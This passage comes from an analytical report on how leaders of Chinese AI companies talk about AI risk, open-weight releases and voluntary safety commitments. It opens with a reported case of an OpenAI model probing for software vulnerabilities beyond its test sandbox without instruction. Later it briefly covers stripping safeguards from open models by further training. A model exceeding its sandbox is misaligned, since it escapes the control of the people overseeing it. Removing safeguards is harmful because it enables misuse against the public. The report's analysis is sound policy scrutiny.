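The one Alibaba comment about an AI system acting outside its limits comes from a staff member, Fu Hongyu. He directs the AI governance center at Alibaba's research institute and leads the research group of its technology ethics committee. On 25 July 2026, he spoke to reporters in Chengdu, where officials from Asia-Pacific economies were meeting to discuss digital policy. National Business Daily asked him about an OpenAI model that had searched for software vulnerabilities during a test without being told to.

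Fu said that this behavior went beyond the sandbox the model was supposed to work in. He thought it revealed an imbalance between attack and defense in cybersecurity. He therefore wanted to strengthen the defenders by using AI to protect power grids, networks and other infrastructure, and he thought China's open models had shown good potential for this.

An engineer worried about loss of control would instead start by asking why the model did something nobody had asked for, and how its developer could have noticed sooner or stopped it. Better defenses would limit the damage from such a model but wouldn't change its tendency to exceed its instructions. *Anquan* can mean either security or safety. Fu treats the incident as a security problem, but it raises at least as much of a question about safety. Fu also recommends something that Alibaba publishes.

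Elsewhere in the interview, Fu spoke more broadly about governance, comparing it to fastening the seat belt in a speeding car. He wanted protection built in at every stage, from data through training to deployment, with feedback from the public. Alibaba may well consult him if it drafts a policy on dangerous models. But he does not decide what the company releases, and his comments are no substitute for a statement by Wu.

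### DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng and Chen Deli

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said almost nothing in public about the dangers of AI. In his last known interview, with the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in July 2024, he guessed that AGI might be two, five or ten years away and expected it within our lifetimes, but he spoke mostly about innovation, hiring, prices and open source. In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek's leadership does not publicly discuss extreme risks.

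Four months after the index came out, DeepSeek did speak. At Wuzhen in November 2025 the founders of five other well-known technology companies from Hangzhou appeared together on stage, and Liang sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher, in his place. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) set out what Chen said. He divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each:

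- **The next three to five years.** People and AI enjoy a "honeymoon" in which they solve harder problems together. Companies should act as evangelists and make AI widely available.
- **Five to ten years from now.** AI begins to replace some jobs. Companies should be whistle-blowers who tell society which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing value.
- **Ten to twenty years from now.** AI may replace human labor widely and destabilize the social order. Companies should become guardians who keep people safe and help to rebuild society.

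Chen gave a reason to expect worse from AI than from earlier industrial revolutions. Past tools were objects, and the intelligence stayed with their users, but AI can itself become an independent "subject" of intelligence and may surpass people. It can therefore take over much of the new work as well as the old, so fewer new jobs appear. Chen insisted that this was not alarmism.

Arguments about loss of control often start from the same premise as Chen's, that AI is an independent agent cleverer than people, and conclude that people may be unable to correct it. Chen drew a conclusion about work instead. He spoke of keeping humans safe, but in his reported remarks the threat comes from mass unemployment and social breakdown, not from AI systems that pursue their own aims.

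Chen sounds more optimistic in Xinhua's report. Shen and colleagues quote his call for companies to be "guardians of humanity", but add that he expected new jobs to emerge as others disappeared and humanity to remain the center of wisdom. This is hard to reconcile with his darker remarks about an AI that surpasses human intellect and creates too few new jobs. Chen may have said both, since people often hedge on stage. State media also had reason to emphasize his optimism, because the government helps run the summit. The darker remarks, which Geopolitechs reported in more detail, are therefore better evidence of what was distinctive about his speech.

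Chen's remedy is weak because it relies on the companies that put people out of work to warn them and later protect them, and he did not explain what would make a company do this when it costs money. Outsiders could at least check whether a company acts as a whistle-blower, because it would have to publish a list of the occupations its models can take over, but the role of guardian is too vague to check.

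Chen's speech nevertheless deserves more weight than most staff opinions. He was standing in for the founder of DeepSeek, which rarely speaks publicly and reportedly needs official approval to deal with the media, so he is unlikely to have been improvising. He also raised an unwelcome subject at a celebratory event. But DeepSeek did not follow up on the speech, and its speaker at Wuzhen a year later kept to the official theme of open source.

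### MiniMax: Yan Junjie

Of the dangers of AI, Yan Junjie has spoken most clearly about monopoly, which he thinks will not happen. In "Everyone's AI", his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, he argued that no single organization or small group of organizations would control AI. He gave three reasons. First, developers align their models toward different goals, so one model is reliable at programming while another is pleasant to talk to, and several can do well at once. Second, many products now combine several models and tools, which reduces the advantage of owning the best model. Third, openly published models had come close to the best closed ones.

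Yan uses "alignment", a central term in AI safety, to mean choosing a product's character and skills, and his point is about competition. His argument addresses only who owns the technology, and preventing a monopoly doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Having many competing developers keeps one company from holding all the power, but each of them could also release a dangerous model, and competition gives each a reason to hurry. Tang Jie had to face this problem in his July 2026 letter because he called for both openness and strict safety.

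Yan's latest major statement is a letter to staff dated 10 July 2026. In it he gave up his pay, promised shares and wrote that markets would fluctuate and outsiders would make noise, but that the company's direction would not change. The press accounts of the letter mention no danger from AI. Its focus on commitment probably reflects the fall in the company's share price that week. National Business Daily reported that shares amounting to almost half the company had just become free to sell, and that the price fell by 18% on 9 July and by nearly 10% the next day.

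Tang wrote his letter, dated a day later, in much the same circumstances, but he included a long passage on safety and Yan, as far as the coverage shows, did not. Shareholder pressure can't fully explain the difference, because both men faced it. Tang faced less, though, since Zhipu's share price had risen by more than 13% on the day its first investors could sell, and this left him freer to discuss other things.

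### 01.AI: Kai-Fu Lee

Kai-Fu Lee, the head of 01.AI, has written more about the dangers of AI than the other four leaders combined, nearly all of it before his company began selling models. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he estimated that it would be technically possible to automate 40 to 50% of jobs in the United States within ten to twenty years. He gave little weight to fears about superintelligence, because nobody knew how to build general intelligence, and called unemployment and inequality the real AI crisis. He proposed a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who care for others, serve their communities or study.

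Three years later, Lee wrote about a danger he considered a matter of survival. His September 2021 essay for The Atlantic, *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, described weapons that search for, select and kill people with no human involvement. The first two revolutions were gunpowder and nuclear arms. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return, but Lee pointed out that a swarm of small, cheap drones may be impossible to trace to its sender. He discussed three remedies and saw practical difficulties with each: requiring a human to approve every lethal decision, banning the weapons outright, and regulating them.

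This warning about catastrophic misuse is more specific than anything the other four leaders have said. Lee could make it without changing his mind about superintelligence, because the weapons he feared need good sensors, good aim and an owner who wants to kill, but not general intelligence.

After Lee founded 01.AI in 2023, his interviews turned to business. That year he told The Information that Chinese AI start-ups were in a "qualifying round", in which they had to prove they could build a good model before worrying about revenue and profit. He discussed job losses again in 2024, when he told Fortune that his old prediction that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027 was proving uncannily accurate. In June 2026 he was explaining why 01.AI had stopped competing to build foundation models.

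Lee's case only partly fits the idea that a commercial interest makes people quiet about danger. He became quieter about weapons when he started to build models, but he kept predicting enormous job losses. Such predictions can help a company that sells AI to employers, because they imply that the product works. Since 01.AI gave up training very large models, he has had less reason to play down their risks. If Lee still thinks about autonomous weapons as he did in 2021, he could now say so with little risk to his business.

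### What their silence can show

| Person | Danger named | Remedy proposed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Stagnation | More innovation | 18 May 2023 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Robotaxi accidents | Put passengers first; wait for regulators' approval | 11 February 2025 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Near-term pressure on jobs | New work such as data labeling | November 2025 |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | None in the reported keynotes | None | September 2025 and September 2026 |
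| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | A bubble in data centers | None | March 2025 |
| Fu Hongyu, Alibaba staff | Cyberattacks by AI that exceeds its limits | Stronger defenses, with help from open models | 25 July 2026 |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | None known | None | Last known interview July 2024 |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek staff | Mass unemployment and social disorder | Companies warn, then protect | November 2025 |
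| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Monopoly, which he does not expect | Many developers, open models | 26 July 2025 |
| Kai-Fu Lee, before 01.AI | Unemployment and inequality | Pay for care, service and study | 2018 |
| Kai-Fu Lee, before 01.AI | Autonomous weapons | Human approval, a ban or regulation | September 2021 |

A leader's failure to mention a danger is more revealing when he had an obvious occasion to raise it. Nobody expects a discussion of human extinction on an earnings call, so we can't infer what Wu fears from his remarks of November 2026. His keynotes are better evidence, because he announced in them that machines would surpass people and rebuild themselves, and a speaker who thought this dangerous would have to leave out a good deal to avoid mentioning it. Li's answers in Dubai and to Time are better evidence still, because others had raised the subject of worries or safeguards, and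 his replies show which dangers come to his mind first. Liang is silent on nearly every subject, so we can learn least from his silence on this one.

Fear of the authorities explains why a chief executive would avoid criticizing policy, but it explains less well why he would avoid talking about AI risk. afraw describes how many founders retreated into technical jargon or said nothing after Jack Ma's 2020 speech and the campaign against technology companies that followed. The ride-hailing company Didi paid a $1.2 billion fine, and Wang Xing, who runs the delivery company Meituan, came under scrutiny for posting an old poem that readers took as criticism of the state. But Zhang and Tang have spoken and signed statements about AI risk without any visible punishment, so Chinese company leaders can evidently raise the subject if they want to.

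A search for the phrase "loss of control" could miss leaders who voice the worry in other words. Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), a project of CISS, Tsinghua University's security research center. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, however they define control. A search for similar words can also turn up statements about other dangers. Li spoke of "controllable" AI in 2018, but the danger he described was hacking.

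A leader's silence also doesn't prove that his engineers ignore the danger. But Li, Wu, Liang and Yan have not publicly described a capability that would make them hold back a model, so nobody outside their companies can quote their own words when asking them to stop.

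## Why do they argue for open weights?

All six companies have published the weights of at least some of their models, and most of their leaders defend the practice as good for the world. They argue that wide access to AI is fair and frees countries from foreign suppliers, that openness attracts talent and speeds up research, that nobody should monopolize AI, and that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. Only the argument about scrutiny directly concerns catastrophic risk. Robin Li of Baidu opposed open weights until early 2025 and changed course for a more practical reason.

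### Fair access

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, made the fairness argument on 7 October 2026 at Wave by Vento, a technology and investment conference in Turin. According to 澎湃新闻, he compared open AI to a top university that admits students from around the world and gives them financial aid. He said AI developers should share their progress in the same way, and called this a philosophical choice by Chinese companies.

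Tsai said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November that openness was especially valuable for developing countries and for languages with few speakers. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing and leaves no less for anyone else, so a small company or a hospital in a poor country can use a model it could never have built. It can also train the model further on texts in its own language, which the original developer may have no commercial reason to do.

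At Wuzhen he also claimed that only open source can make AI widespread ("只有开源才能普及"). According to Guangming Online, a state-run news site, he said as evidence that Alibaba had published more than 470 Qwen models, that these had been downloaded more than 4 billion times, and that other developers had built more than 330,000 models from them. The figures show wide use but not how many people benefit, since one company's computers may download the same model many times.

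Tsai's "only" is too strong, because ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people with closed models. Alibaba doesn't always follow the principle either. It did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its strongest model when it came out in September 2025. Tsai could more easily defend the narrower claim that open models reach people whom closed services cannot or will not serve. Even then, the largest models need expensive hardware, so free weights help most where someone can pay for it.

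### Independence from foreign suppliers

In Turin, Tsai spoke mainly about Europe. He called open source "the only way to go" for European AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI that a country depends on (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*). He said no country wants to rely entirely on another's technology, because a change of government could lead the supplier to cut it off. He also urged Europe to build its own computing centers, run and train models there, and use its factories' data as an advantage, according to IT之家, which relayed Bloomberg's account.

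This is a good argument, though a limited one. A company that uses a closed model depends on the developer and the developer's government, either of which can withdraw the service. A company that has the weights on its own machines can keep using the model even if relations between the two countries collapse.

But this protects only the model that Europe already has. To get the next one, Europe would need Alibaba or a competitor to keep publishing models and Beijing to allow it. Popa noted in July that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best open models. Europe would also still need chips. Asked in Turin about American chip restrictions, Tsai said they had driven Chinese companies to innovate, and compared this to growing up without rich parents.

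Tsai adapted the argument to his audience. In Turin, he appealed to sovereignty when speaking to founders and investors. At Wuzhen, according to the finance outlet 三言财经, he said that openness keeps AI from belonging only to a few technological powers and narrows the gap between countries. The Turin remarks are slightly better evidence of what he believes, because the Wuzhen speech repeated the summit's official theme, but in Turin he was also telling the audience something it wanted to hear.

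### Talent and faster progress

In a July 2024 interview with 暗涌, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the fullest account of how openness helps research. DeepSeek had recently published V2, a model whose new design needed only 5% to 13% of the memory used by the usual design. The interviewer asked how the company could protect itself if competitors copied such inventions.

Liang replied that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, whose members learn by doing the work. In his view, the company loses nothing by publishing, and researchers get a sense of achievement when others build on their ideas. In *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated translation of the interview, he calls open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".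 Asked whether DeepSeek would later close its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done, he said it would not.

National pride was also part of his reasoning. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had made money from technology that others invented, and China should now contribute instead of "freeriding". He credited Nvidia's lead in AI chips to the whole Western technical community, whose members share plans and knowledge. He thought Chinese chip projects often struggled because they lacked such a community and got their information second-hand.

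Yan Junjie of MiniMax made a similar case in January 2025, when his company published weights for the first time. He told the Chinese outlet LatePost that if he could start again, he would publish them from the first day. He argued that the technology develops faster because outsiders praise what works, criticize what doesn't and contribute improvements.

Most of these benefits come from publishing research, which a company can do without publishing weights. A paper on DeepSeek's memory-saving design earns its inventors respect and lets other experts build on it, but readers still need a great deal of money and skill to train a model. Anyone with suitable computers can run downloaded weights immediately. Tsai conflated publishing research with publishing weights in Turin when he complained that closed American labs no longer write papers because they don't want to share. A lab could address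 that complaint by publishing its methods while keeping its weights private.

Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote that superintelligence and the research to keep it under control must advance together. That becomes harder if openness speeds up the building of powerful models more than the work on controlling them.

### Nobody should own AI

Liang's views on monopoly come from a nearly four-hour meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, a transcript of which leaked two months later. 虎嗅 published it in full but warned that it was produced by speech-recognition software and tidied up by AI without separating the speakers, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. But an institution that invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that the content was genuine. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round (ChinaTalk, *The DeepSeek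 Thesis*). The transcript is therefore probably reliable about his main arguments but not about his exact words.

Liang told the investors that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and that history would abandon any company that tried to keep those gains for itself. He said DeepSeek was more likely to succeed in building AGI if it limited its share. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that he wanted a mechanism to guarantee this limit. Open weights can serve as one, because if DeepSeek charged far more than its costs, another company could offer the same model for less.

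Liang also questioned the motives of Zhipu, a competitor that publishes its models too. He said its openness feels forced, while DeepSeek intended to be open from the start. He gave no evidence for this in the published extracts, and he was raising money at the time.

Tang's argument is more political. In his letter of July 2026, he wrote that frontier AI should not belong to a few people, and that a few rules should not be able to take it back at any moment ("不应被少数规则随时收回"). He offered GLM-5.2 as proof that Zhipu meant this. The company was publishing the model under the MIT license, which lets anyone download, alter and sell it. Yan, by contrast, had predicted in July 2025 that no monopoly would form, citing the strength of open models as one reason.

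Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI questions whether companies that keep their models closed can survive. His company published the weights of its first large model, Yi-34B, in November 2023. In March 2025 he told Bloomberg Television that OpenAI was spending $7 billion or $8 billion a year, at a massive loss, while a competitor offered its model for free.

Even people who worry mainly about catastrophe should take the concern about monopoly seriously. If AGI is as powerful as Tang expects, a single company or government that controlled it might be able to dominate everyone else. But open weights only partly solve this problem. In the scenario Tang's letter takes from Google DeepMind, superintelligence comes from running 100 million copies of a model at once. Even if everyone had the weights, whoever owned the most chips would still have most of the power.

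### How Robin Li changed his mind

Robin Li was the most prominent Chinese critic of open weights in 2024. In remarks to Baidu staff that reached the press that April, he said that closed models would stay ahead permanently because selling access to them pays for the talent and computing power that the next model needs. He said Baidu could also use its large closed model to produce small ones that beat open models of the same size. He added that other companies would publish weights anyway, so the world did not need Baidu to do it too.

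Li also rejected the comparison with open-source software such as Linux. Thousands of programmers improve Linux by reading its code and sending in corrections, but he did not think outsiders could improve a published model this way. In July 2024 he called open models an "IQ tax" (智商税), Chinese slang for money people waste because they don't know better. He said closed models were more powerful and cheaper to run.

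DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025, and on 14 February Baidu announced that it would publish its next generation of models, Ernie 4.5. Li explained the decision on an earnings call four days later. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that publishing the best models greatly helps adoption, because people try an open model out of curiosity.

On 30 June 2025 Baidu released ten Ernie 4.5 models under a license that permits commercial use. The largest had 424 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. That November Baidu presented the more powerful Ernie 5.0 but offered it only through its own services. By the end of 2025, Baidu was therefore using open models to win users while keeping its best model closed.

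This policy still fits Li's 2024 view that a company should sell access to its strongest model, although he had come to accept that openness attracts users, which R1 had made hard to deny. He did not adopt Tsai's argument about fairness or Liang's about culture. His explanation is more believable than most because he admitted to investors that he had learned from a competitor and claimed no higher motive.

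In 2024 Li opposed open weights because he thought they produced worse models and less money. He later accepted them because they brought in users. He didn't base either position on danger, so people worried about misuse would have welcomed his opposition in 2024, but his reasons wouldn't have supported their case.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Tang claims that openness reduces danger. In his July 2026 letter, he writes that real *anquan* rests on broad participation, sharing and oversight "in the sunlight" (阳光下), not on closing technology off. The passage's title describes an open ecosystem as the underlying logic of both wide access and safety governance. Since he connects *anquan* with governance here, he seems to mean the dangers of AI in general, not just hackers.

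A good argument for open weights is that they let outsiders test a model independently. The developer of a closed model mostly checks its own work, and it could lose money if it finds a serious problem. Outsiders can query the model, but the developer can block them or change the model at any time. With the weights, they can run any test as often as they like, examine what happens inside the model, and publish the results without asking permission. The interpretability research that Tang has promised to fund depends on this access, so independent researchers can do it on GLM-5.2 but not on a closed model.

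Public bodies already use this access. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research center are testing Chinese open models alongside American and European ones. Open weights let them do this without relying on a Chinese company to run the tests or describe the results honestly.

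But making open software secure requires fixing flaws as well as finding them. When someone discovers a hole in Linux, programmers repair it, and users install the new version because they want to be safe. A person who wants a model's help with a pathogen will keep the old version, and the developer cannot recall it. Even if Alibaba found something dangerous in its original Qwen models, it could not correct the 330,000 models that others have built from them.

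Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and anyone who has the weights can train it further. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer can monitor its own service and block users who misuse it, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy.

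Outside scrutiny therefore protects best when it happens before release. A developer could give the weights to independent testers under contract, wait for their findings and then decide whether to publish. This would provide most of the oversight that Tang wants without giving a dangerous model to everyone. He might object that someone would have to choose the testers, which again gives power to a few. That objection about who should hold power has some merit, but it doesn't show that immediate publication is safer.

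Whether the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the danger depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model that provides little more information about pathogens than a textbook adds little danger, and the benefits of openness easily outweigh it. The balance changes if a model can guide an untrained person through working with pathogens. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought Chinese rules might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier so quickly.

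### Do the leaders answer the objection?

None of the six companies' leaders is known to have explained, in his own words, what should happen if a published model turns out to be dangerous. Tang comes closest, but he sees it as an advantage that a published model cannot be taken back, because he wants no government or company to be able to deprive developers of AI. Zhipu would also be unable to take a model back from a terrorist who had downloaded it.

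His plan to build ethics and law into the model's basic values could be the start of an answer, because such values might be harder to remove than a filter added at the end. But he doesn't connect this idea with open weights, and anyone who downloads a model can change any part of it through further training. He also promises that Zhipu will take part in international governance to prevent the misuse of AI, without saying how that would work for a model anyone can alter in private.

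Tsai did talk about *anquan* at Wuzhen, but he meant data security. He said that people in Europe had told him they worried about closed companies controlling AI, and he replied that an organization that runs an open model in its own data center can keep its data secure. This protects users' secrets but doesn't stop users from harming other people with the model. He mentioned AI ethics and governance only as problems that everyone should work on together.

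Lee's 2021 essay raised a similar objection about cheap, untraceable drones. A powerful open model is also easy to copy and hard to trace once someone runs it in private. Lee is not known to have applied the objection to open models, and his company now depends on those released by other developers.

Liang promised more openness than any of the others. He told investors that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model, because he saw no benefit in closing it, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The financial outlet 机构调研记 adds that he ruled out publishing a weaker model while keeping a better one for internal use. In 刘's slightly more cautious account, he said the strongest model would very probably be open.

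The promise matters because Liang expects to build models that can develop their own next version. He told the same meeting that this recursive self-improvement will be possible once models can keep learning as people do. The published accounts of the meeting record no exception to the promise for such a model. When he discussed competitors running DeepSeek's models, he said his only worry was that they would not manage to get them working, meaning that few companies have the skill to run such models cheaply. This difficulty might keep some criminals out too, but a group that wants to do serious harm doesn't need to run the model cheaply.

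ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four hours of conversation. Liang's silence is more informative than his refusal to give interviews, because he was speaking privately and at length about the technology he most wants to build. Investors may not have wanted to hear about catastrophe, but he told them other unwelcome things, such as that DeepSeek would not try to maximize its profits.

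The clearest acknowledgment of the safety objection to open weights is in DeepSeek's paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025 with Liang as corresponding author. Its ethics and safety statement warned that users could trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training of a public model could weaken its built-in protections. A large team signed the paper, so these may not be Liang's own words. The paper also reported that R1 was only moderately safe by itself and did better with DeepSeek's additional risk controls, which people who download the weights can leave out.

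## What safety promises have the companies made, and have they kept them?

The six companies have signed agreements that require at least a partial answer to what they would do with a model too dangerous to publish, but their leaders have not given an answer in their own words. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined an international agreement made in Seoul. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu signed a Chinese one. In November 2026, Zhipu helped write a detailed guide to deciding when a model's weights are safe to release.

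### What the Seoul commitments require

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. A company that signs them agrees to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. For example, a company might decide not to tolerate a model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. It would then have to explain why it chose that threshold, check how close each new model comes to it, and describe in advance what it would do if a model crossed it.

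The signatories also make a much stronger promise in the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. They agreed to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

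Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. The official list, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organizations joined on Friday, 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as MiniMax, 01.AI and two American companies, the chipmaker Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic. The Paris summit began the following Monday, so they had three days to meet the deadline.

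01.AI's signature is odd because the company had stopped developing very large models the month before. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which 01.AI no longer planned to build. MiniMax and Zhipu could also argue that their models are exempt because they trail the most advanced American models. But the promise to publish a framework applied to every signatory.

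### Who published a framework, and who did not

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework, a finding first posted in November 2025. It also found that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to keep the promise, including five that were not Chinese. (The lead author is James Zhang of Tsinghua University, not Zhipu's Zhang Peng.)

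METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that five signatories outside China failed to keep the promise: Inflection AI and IBM in the United States, Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither had covered severe risks as promised. Three of the thirteen Western signatories failed, compared with all three Chinese ones.

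Lack of time or money doesn't fully explain the Chinese companies' failures. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on the same day as Nvidia and Magic, which had both published a framework by the end of 2025, even though Magic is also a small company.

A company can publish a safety framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider".

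Western companies have also weakened their published safety promises. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But outsiders could notice these changes only because the companies had published their promises. If Zhipu or MiniMax has an internal rule about dangerous models, it could drop the rule without outsiders knowing.

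The three Chinese companies' position has changed little since then. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Zhipu said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Zhipu had still not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for its next edition. MiniMax and 01.AI have no known framework either, almost 22 months after the deadline.

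This failure matters most for the promise not to develop or deploy. In Seoul in 2024, Zhipu accepted a condition under which it would stop, but it never specified the threshold, so nothing can trigger the promise. MiniMax never specified a threshold either, so nothing can trigger its promise. Tang Jie's letter of July 2026 contains no condition under which Zhipu would stop.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

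Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) in December 2024. They included Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Zhang and colleagues. Singer says sixteen of the seventeen had not made such promises before. The other must be Zhipu, the only Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments by then. All six companies have therefore signed at least one of the two texts.

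The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that takes guidance from China's industry ministry, led the effort. A think tank under the same ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced it. These ties to the ministry give the promises more weight than a private pledge would have. Singer says that recommendations and a joint pledge from the alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that sign may therefore be seeing early versions of rules they will later have to obey.

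The signatories agreed to test models before release and throughout their use. The tests include alignment checks and red teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user would. The companies also promised to fix vulnerabilities quickly, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and give staff clear responsibility for safety. Much of this closely resembles the Seoul text, and Singer thinks the drafters took it directly from there.

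The Chinese text has more detailed requirements than the Seoul text for protecting data and critical infrastructure, which fits the use of *anquan* in its title, a word that means both "safety" and "security". Unlike the Seoul text, it also has a line on suitable safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul text mentions model weights only in its provision on protecting unreleased ones, so it offers little guidance to a company that plans to release its weights openly.

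But the Chinese commitments set no red lines. A signatory has to look for dangers but doesn't have to decide in advance which ones would make it hold back a model. Singer suggests that red lines might have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it supported AI and would not regulate it too heavily.

An updated version followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and five more companies signed. It asks signatories to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. It also asks each company to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to set up specialized teams, but it still contains no thresholds. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have signed this version, according to the Future of Life Institute.

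Outsiders can confirm only some of what the companies promised. The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. In September 2025 Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, a model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, along with a technical report and the tests used to measure it. The commitments call for this kind of protection for open models, but users can choose not to install it.

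Testing is harder to confirm. Only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. They also note reports that DeepSeek tested whether its models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but DeepSeek did not publish the results. The Chinese commitments are easier to keep than the Seoul ones, and violations are harder to detect, because a company can run a test, find something alarming and release the model anyway without breaking them.

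In July 2025 CAICT itself rated 15 models that write computer code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT placed nine at medium risk, three at low risk and one in the safest category. The other two were high-risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people with no expertise could get complete attack code out of a model. But CAICT anonymized most of its results, so the public cannot tell which company made the two high-risk models or whether it corrected them.

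### Zhipu's framework for open weights

In a document written with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, Zhipu came closer to describing when a company should withhold a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers only open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the most advanced models. It starts from the premise that most safety measures depend on control over how people use a model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. Tang had presented it as an advantage that nobody can take an open model back, but his own staff and their co-authors treat it as the central danger.

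The process has six stages. In **risk identification**, the developer works out how open release could lead to harm. The harm may be deliberate, as when someone strips out a model's safeguards and shares the altered version, or accidental. A company that trains a model further on harmless data can weaken its safeguards without noticing, and a flaw in one popular model can spread to thousands of products that the original developer cannot repair.

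At the **risk thresholds** stage, the developer applies red and yellow lines. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that stronger safety measures are needed. Tse and colleagues take both from a general framework that Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory updated in July 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its first edition, from July 2025, included a red line against making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. A model would cross a yellow line earlier, for example when its scores on biology tests suggest that it is nearing the red line.

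**Risk analysis** means testing whether the model has reached a risk threshold. For open models, testers retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, because an ordinary test shows only what it does with its safeguards in place. They also compare it with tools already available to measure how much danger the release would add. A model that outperforms the best closed models needs the most thorough testing and an outside audit, while one far below them needs much less.

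In **risk evaluation** the developer sorts the model into one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the full weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Restrict access or release in steps |
| Red | The model has crossed a red line | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

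**Risk mitigation** covers ways of making the model safer. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable methods, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But a user can still give a filtered model a dangerous document and ask for help with it. Safeguards added after training are much weaker. Researchers have found that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can undo some attempts to make it forget dangerous knowledge.

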